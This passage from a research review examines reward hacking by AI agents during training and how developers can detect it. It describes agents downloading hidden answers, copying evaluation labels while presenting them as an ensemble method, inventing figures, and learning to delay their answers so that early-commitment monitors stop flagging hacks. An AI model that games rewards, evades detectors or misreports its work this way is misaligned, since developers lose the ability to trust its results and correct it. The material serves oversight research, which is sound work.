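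The rate rose for all 13 models, although the increases from near zero are too small to be convincing individually. Some of the rise could be due to decoys, since the hard tasks also contain more of them and an agent that opens one may trigger a flag. Thaman nevertheless describes the available exploits as unchanged.

This effect comes from honest work being harder, since nobody penalised the models between the two versions. In the worked model, it corresponds to lowering the reward for honest work from 0.8 to 0.35, which cuts the crossing time from 64 steps to 12. It supports one part of the argument for a shift, that agents choose exploits partly by comparing them with honest work. Thaman doesn't break down the hard-task exploits by category, so we can't tell from the figures whether models switched from one exploit to another.

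Agents can also combine several weaknesses in one run. Zheng and colleagues assembled 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, and people marked each exploit and the weaknesses it relied on. Agents used at least one exploit in 69% of these runs, usually after starting with legitimate work. Some prompts encouraged exploits, so 69% isn't an estimate of how often agents hack in ordinary use.

In one run, an agent had to work out which records from a telecom company referred to the same entity. It found the task's public source repository, downloaded the hidden answers, converted them into the required format and passed all ten tests. The exploit was possible only because the agent could reach the answers online and the scorer checked only the final file, with no record of how the agent had produced it. Another agent solved the same task from the supplied data and got the same reward.

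A detector that covers the download would flag the whole run, so an exploit with several steps gives developers several chances to catch it. But the scorer's weakness would remain, so if the agent found the answers at an address the detector doesn't list, or recalled them from memory, the same conversion would earn full reward again. The study looked at finished runs, and doesn't show whether agents rebuild an exploit this way after one of its parts is penalised.

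### A model that kept finding loopholes

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when each new exploit leads to a new rule. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 of them based on real regulations with the historical amendments removed. The model Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the outcome. In one setting, the model had to get a traveller to a destination as cheaply as possible. It proposed buying a ticket to a more distant city with a stopover at the destination, and getting off there with only carry-on luggage.

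Whenever the model succeeded with a loophole, the system wrote a rule against it and added the rule to the prompt. A strategy that broke any of these rules earned no reward. Across the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered loopholes matching 61% of the amendments that real institutions had made.

The researchers extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the settings. The best scores came early, but the model continued to find loopholes until the end. Many of the later strategies kept the old mechanism and changed just enough to satisfy the wording of the new rules, so they were often the same exploit by an unlisted route. The rules made this easy because they tended to forbid a visible detail rather than the mechanism.

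Liu and colleagues also multiplied the penalties within each setting's scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20. With larger penalties, the model took longer to find its first loophole, but the number of historical loopholes it found barely changed. This matches the worked model, where λ has no effect on an exploit it doesn't apply to.

The design encourages a search for new strategies more than most agent training does. A valid strategy earned an extra 0.5 if it beat the best score so far. The prompt also listed every forbidden loophole, whereas a penalised agent usually has to infer what the detector covers. The main figure overstates the effect of training, because sampling the untrained model many times, with no added rules, found 54% of the historical loopholes. The model also wrote plans for a simulator run by another language model rather than acting with tools.

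### Evidence against a shift

Penalties don't always push agents towards other exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, the penalised model went back to solving the task, and its true reward kept improving during training. But the penalty covered every exploit in that game, so the model had no unpenalised one to switch to.

A penalty might also weaken an agent's general tendency to cheat. In the worked model, the unpenalised exploit would then start with a lower share. When honest work seldom succeeds, a tenfold drop in that share delays the exploit's spread by only a few steps. The delay would be longer if honest work earned nearly as much as the exploit, and training might end before the exploit had spread.

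The experiments of Lu and colleagues and those of Beigi and colleagues also conflict less than they appear to. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the execution detectors covered the planted loopholes, and hacking stayed near zero. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model that was already hacking moved to one known loophole that remained open. A shift seems likely when the agent tries an uncovered exploit reasonably often and the exploit earns clearly more than honest work. It seems much less likely when either condition is missing.

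### Adding penalties during training

Developers can respond by updating the list of penalised behaviours during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, automated this for two tasks without checkable answers: replying to a patient as a counsellor and writing short stories. The reward came from a preference model, which predicts which of two responses people would prefer.

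Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts together with their scores and the current penalties. It looks for undesirable behaviour that the preference model seems to reward, and can add one new penalty, written as a short description. A smaller model then checks every rollout against the whole list:

training reward = preference score − 0.5 × number of listed behaviours found

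A penalty is removed from the list when no sampled rollout triggers it. Training continues while the larger model updates the list, so the updates don't slow training down.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps with and without these penalties and measured quality on separate benchmarks.

| Result | Counselling, no penalties | Counselling, evolving penalties | Stories, no penalties | Stories, evolving penalties |
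|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best point in training | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Final step | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the preference score kept rising while response quality fell. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. With penalties, the preference score was lower and quality was higher on both benchmarks.

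In counselling, the system found 20 behaviours to penalise. Some rare ones disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. At the end of training, the model's replies averaged more than four of the 20 behaviours without penalties and fewer than two with them.

The list can include only what the larger model notices. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With evolving penalties, it grew in the same way until a penalty targeted that opening, so the other penalties already in force did not generalise to it.

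Sampling also makes rare behaviour hard to notice. The 32 rollouts are two from each of 16 groups, and Baldo and colleagues keep a proposed penalty only if the behaviour appears in at least two groups. A behaviour that occurs in 1% of rollouts, spread evenly across prompts, has about a 4% chance of meeting that condition in a given sample. The chance rises to 47% if the behaviour occurs in 5% of rollouts, and to 84% if it occurs in 10%.

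In the worked model, an inspection at step 5 would probably miss the uncovered exploit, which makes up only 2.5% of rollouts at that point. An inspection at step 10 would almost certainly include enough examples of it. If a penalty then lowered the exploit's reward to −0.5, honest work would again make up more than 99% of rollouts by step 15. Evolving penalties can therefore work even when they start late, provided that the inspecting model recognises the exploit.

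Exploits are likely to be harder to recognise in agents. A repeated opening word is visible in any reply, but an agent's exploit may depend on one command among hundreds, and an answer recalled from memory can look like good work. Nobody appears to have tested evolving penalties on agents that use tools. Adding penalties would also penalise more honest rollouts by mistake. With 20 penalties, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, about 18% of honest rollouts would be penalised.

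Lu and colleagues' system can find some new exploits without recognising the method used. For tasks with very few tests, it generates five new inputs and runs the passing solutions from a GRPO group on them. Correct programs should give the same outputs, so if the outputs differ, at least one program is wrong. The system then adds a test based on the new inputs instead of penalising the rollout. They report that this cut hacking on such tasks tenfold. If all the solutions share the same mistake, their outputs will agree, so the system also checks unanimous outputs against the task's instructions. This approach could catch much of the special-casing that the three detectors miss, but it only works on tasks where developers can rerun the agent's work on new inputs.

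## Checking whether a penalty changed behaviour

Suppose a detector flags 18% of an agent's rollouts before developers add a penalty and 2% after training with it. The drop alone can't show whether the agent stopped reward hacking, learned to evade the detector or switched to another exploit, because training lowers whatever the penalty measures. To tell these cases apart, developers need to know the detector's recall on the trained agent's rollouts or have evidence independent of the detector.

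### What a 2% flag rate can mean

If the detector never flags an honest rollout, the true hacking rate is the flag rate divided by recall. The table shows what a flag rate of 2% implies, with and without false positives.

| Recall | Hacking rate, no false positives | Hacking rate, 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 40% | 25% |

If recall was 90% before training and there were no false positives, the original 18% flag rate meant that 20% of rollouts were hacks. Hacking has since fallen to about 2% of rollouts if recall is still 90%, but has doubled to 40% if recall is now 5%. Recall can drop that far without any change to the detector, as in the earlier example where only the rare kind of hack remained after training.

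The last column uses the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges:

hacking rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

If the detector flagged 2% of honest rollouts, they could account for every flag, and the estimate would be zero at any recall.

A detector that flags nothing gives no information about how much it misses. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case from ordinary software quality control. An automatic check on a food-ordering agent failed none of 100 conversations, but people found 23 distinct defects in them. An LLM judge also noted a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations with the agent. The judge's notes had no effect on the automatic check, which responded only to crashes and a few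 fixed rules.

### How well detectors do on fixed data

Developers might hope to take the recall figure from a benchmark. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six low-cost language models as detectors on 5,021 responses from six public datasets. It reports AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random hack higher than a random honest response. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two of the datasets cover agents using tools over many steps, and the table gives percent accuracy on those separately.

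| Detector | AUC, all data | Accuracy, tool-using agents | Accuracy, other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 80.2 | 96.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 82.5 | 95.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 81.2 | 91.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 76.2 | 88.3 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 83.0 | 73.6 |

The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, had an AUC of 0.960 but became unavailable before it could score one of the agent datasets. For the first four models in the table, accuracy was 10.7–15.9 percentage points lower on the agent runs and recall about 25–28 points lower. Tool use may not be the reason for these drops, because the agent runs also differ in length, in the kinds of hack and in how people labelled them. The researchers left out anything longer than 32,000 tokens, which removed 153 of the 572 runs in one agent dataset, so the results provide little evidence about very long runs.

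A 4-billion-parameter model trained as a detector on examples from six datasets had an AUC of 0.997 on other examples from the same datasets. When tested on a dataset kept out of training, it averaged 0.895, and on one such dataset it scored 0.729, well below the 0.869 the model had scored before it was trained as a detector. A detector can therefore be nearly perfect on data from the sources it was trained on and much worse on data from elsewhere. This matters because an agent in training keeps producing new material.

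*Terminal Wrench* gives some idea of how much detection depends on what an agent writes about its work. A GPT-5.4 judge scored three versions of the collection's hacks and compared them with 2,352 honest runs.

| Version of the hacking runs | AUC | Recall at a 5% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning reworded to remove mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| All commentary removed, leaving actions and outputs | 0.92 | 44% |

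AUC fell only slightly, while recall fell by almost half. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that flag a large share of honest runs, so recall at a low false-positive rate is the better guide for a penalty. The honest runs have the same average score in all three comparisons, so they apparently still included their commentary. Removing it from the honest runs as well might have changed the figures.

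These hacks came from agents instructed to look for exploits, while the honest runs came from agents without those instructions. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) repeated the test with the same judge prompt and also scored runs where the agent had the instructions but didn't hack. Those runs had a median score of 0.94, compared with 0.05 for the ordinary honest runs. The judge evidently reacts to signs of the instructions, which an agent in training wouldn't normally have. Those signs may also account for some of its recall on the hacks.

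All the honest runs in *Terminal Wrench* succeeded, but many honest rollouts in training fail, and a detector can flag a clumsy failure as an attempted hack. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false positives on honest failures separately from those on honest successes.

Better test data would solve some of these problems, but the stored hacks in it would not change in response to their scores. A penalised agent produces more of the hacks that score low, which is how the judges of Wong and colleagues lost accuracy during training.

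### Three detectors that passed the same check

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, checked detectors on fixed data and then trained Llama 3.1 8B against those that passed. The model wrote short Python programs and was rewarded for passing the one test it could see for each problem. Two more tests were hidden and didn't affect the reward. The usual exploit was a program that just returned the visible test's expected answer. Zhou and Tao counted a rollout as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, and as an honest pass if it passed all three.

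Two of the detectors measure how early the model commits to its answer. The model has to write some reasoning before its code. The researchers cut the reasoning short, make the model write the code immediately, and check whether this code matches the program the model submitted. A program that just returns 7 takes no working out, so the model can often write it after very little reasoning. An early match is therefore indirect evidence that suggests a hack. One detector cuts the reasoning at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and takes a weighted average of the matches. The other cuts it once, at 25%. Both penalties are standardised within the GRPO group, so a rollout loses reward only if it commits earlier than its group's average.

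The remaining detector is an activation probe, trained on rollouts from a run without a penalty. On 256 such rollouts, half of them hacks, the probe had an AUC of 0.775, the five-cut detector 0.751 and the one-cut detector 0.732. All three passed the researchers' threshold of 0.65. An LLM judge had an AUC of 0.505, so the researchers didn't train against it.

The researchers trained the model three times against each detector, using a different random seed each time. Each run lasted 120 steps. They then examined 128 rollouts from each finished model. The last two columns are percentages of those rollouts.

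| Penalty | Seed | Median early-commitment score | Hacks | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | one run | 1 | 98.4 | 0.0 |
| Probe | 0 | 1 | 95.3 | 0.8 |
| Probe | 1 | 1 | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| Probe | 2 | 1 | 96.1 | 0.8 |
| Early commitment, five cuts | 0 | 0 | 15.6 | 42.2 |
| Early commitment, five cuts | 1 | 0 | 93.8 | 0.8 |
| Early commitment, five cuts | 2 | 0 | 88.3 | 3.1 |
| Early commitment, one cut | 0 | 0 | 93.0 | 0.8 |
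| Early commitment, one cut | 1 | 0 | 13.3 | 30.5 |
| Early commitment, one cut | 2 | 0 | 9.4 | 34.4 |

All six runs with an early-commitment penalty ended with a median score of zero, but the share of hacks ranged from 9.4% to 93.8%. A developer who saw only these scores couldn't have identified the three runs that had gone wrong. Average scores wouldn't have helped either. With the one-cut detector, the run with 93% hacks had the lowest average, at 0.020, while the other two runs averaged 0.127 and 0.154.

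The models that hacked had learned to delay the answer. In one run, the model opened every rollout by saying it would first read the test cases carefully, yet 119 of the 120 hacks still returned the visible test's answer. In another, the model opened nearly every rollout with a generic plan of several steps. The answer now came after the cut, so the program forced at the cut no longer matched the final program. Honest programs can also score zero, because the detectors require the two programs to be identical apart from spacing and a model can write a real solution in many ways.

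The early-commitment penalties may still have helped. The probe penalty had almost no effect, for reasons given below, so four runs had no working penalty. All four ended in hacking, compared with three of the six runs with an early-commitment penalty. But if the penalties made no difference, a split this uneven would still occur about one time in six.

The experiment also covers only one model, one main exploit and one training setup, with a very weak constraint on how far the model could move from its starting point. Three runs are too few to show how often either penalty fails or which is better. The runs with less hacking might have shown more of it with further training, since one of the other runs didn't turn to hacking until step 96. Zhou and Tao also discarded and repeated one run in which the model had stopped passing even the visible test. These limitations don't undermine the main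 result, which depends only on one honest-looking run and one hacking run having the same score.

### A probe read at the wrong position

The probe failed for a different reason. In the check on fixed data, the researchers read the model's activations at the end of the code it wrote. During training, their software first added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes", and read the activations after that. The probe's score there was about one billionth at every recorded step, so the penalty subtracted almost nothing and training went much as it would have without it.

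The score was already that low before the model had learned anything, so the low score wasn't evasion. When the researchers applied the same probe to the finished models at the end of the code, the average scores were between 0.58 and 0.68. The question itself didn't cause the low score either. Jiang and colleagues used the same question with their self-report probe, but they had also trained the probe on activations from that position.

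Developers can catch this mistake before training by running known hacks and honest rollouts through the exact software that will compute the penalty. If both get the same score, the detector isn't working in that software, even if it worked well elsewhere.

### Measurements that don't rely on the detector

Zhou and Tao needed hidden tests to tell their runs apart. The table lists what developers can measure and what to expect in each case.

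| Measurement | Agent became honest | Agent evades the detector | Agent shifted to another exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the detector in the penalty | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Hidden tests | More rollouts pass | Many still fail | Many still fail |
| Score recomputed outside the sandbox | Matches the reported score | Often lower | Often lower |
| Detector never used in training | Flags few rollouts | May still flag the exploit | Flags the new exploit only if it covers it |
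| Rate of each exploit | All fall | The old exploit persists | One falls and another rises |
| People reading a random sample | Few hacks | The old exploit in a new form | A new exploit |

Hidden tests are the easiest of these to use for programming tasks, but a program that fails them isn't necessarily a hack. *Countdown-Code* points out that a solution can pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones because it has a bug. In one of Zhou and Tao's runs, 86 of the 113 rollouts they counted as hacks did something other than return the visible answer, and nobody has established what those rollouts did instead.

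The hacking rate also depends on the denominator. A model that fails every visible test has a hacking rate of zero, so *Countdown-Code* measures hacks as a share of the rollouts that pass. By that measure, Zhou and Tao's lowest rate rises from 9.4% to 21%. Developers should also report honest passes as a share of all rollouts, which would reveal whether a model has stopped attempting the tasks.

When an agent's work produces a number rather than a program, developers can recompute the number themselves. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, using a separate container and data that the agents couldn't reach. In one part of the study, they gave 15 models permission to game the scoring and confirmed 505 hacks. Recomputation exposed all but 38 of them. In one hack, an agent copied its anomaly scores from the evaluation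 labels but presented its method as an ensemble of models. The result did not hold on data without a label file.

Some exploits still work when the score is recomputed on new data, because they don't depend on the data. If a summary is scored only on how many of the reference words it contains, an agent can copy in the whole source document, and this will work equally well on new documents. For a task like this, Huang and colleagues changed the measure as well as the data, using an independent score that also penalised length and repetition.

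A detector kept out of training can still catch cheating after the detector used in the penalty has failed. When an agent learned to evade Jiang and colleagues' word-frequency classifier, the classifier's AUC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14, so it usually scored cheats lower than honest solutions. The activation probe, which was not used in training, still caught nearly all of those cheats. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* similarly uses a lenient evaluator for the reward and a strict one only for auditing. However, a separate detector may share the weaknesses of the one used in training, as Wong and colleagues found with their judges. It also becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose between training runs.

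Hidden tests and recomputed scores can show that an agent is still hacking, but not whether it has disguised the old exploit or found a new one. To find that out, developers need to measure the rate of each exploit separately. Detectors can also be much better at catching some exploits than others. A panel of three language models, given only the submitted code and reported score, missed 6.5% of 505 hacks overall. It missed only 2.5% of those that used leaked test data, but 21% of those that tampered with the scorer and 19% of those with invented figures. It also missed four of the seven hacks in which the agent fitted a model to the leaked labels and hard-coded the resulting numbers as if they were expert knowledge. Apart from leakage, these groups are small. But an agent that switched from copying labels to this last method would trigger far fewer flags without hacking any less.

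### Reading a random sample

People can find exploits that nobody has written a test for if they also read rollouts the detector didn't flag. Suppose a detector flags 200 of 10,000 rollouts and all the flags are correct. Developers read 100 of the other 9,800, chosen at random, and find five hacks. They can estimate that the detector missed about 490 hacks, which puts its recall at about 29% and the true hacking rate at about 7%. If recall were 5%, the same sample would contain about 39 hacks, and if it were 90%, there would usually be none. Reading 100 rollouts is enough to distinguish the three cases in the first table.

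Developers have to draw the sample from the rollouts they want to know about. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a study of content moderation, explains that a classifier may make most of its errors on certain kinds of material, so error rates from a convenient test set can be wrong for the material it is used on.

Having a judge examine only the rollouts that an initial screen selects can also miss a lot of hacking. Jiang and colleagues first labelled their data this way. When they extended the judging to many of the remaining rollouts, the number of known shortcuts rose from 25,860 to 34,273, so the screen had missed about a quarter of them.

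Reading failed rollouts can also show what kind of failures they are. Zhou and Tao read 30 failed rollouts from each of their three runs with less hacking. In 88 of the 90, the model had made a real attempt at a general solution, so those models hadn't given up.

People need to read long agent runs to the end. Huang and colleagues studied runs where nobody had told the agent to hack, and in the 51 where they could find the first sign of hacking, it came a median of 71% of the way through. Even a complete record doesn't always show whether the agent hacked. The code-only panel had missed 33 hacks, three of which the researchers set aside as possibly legitimate. Language models that reviewed the full record of the other 30 still cleared nine, mostly cases where judging the method required checking the mathematics behind the agent's claim.
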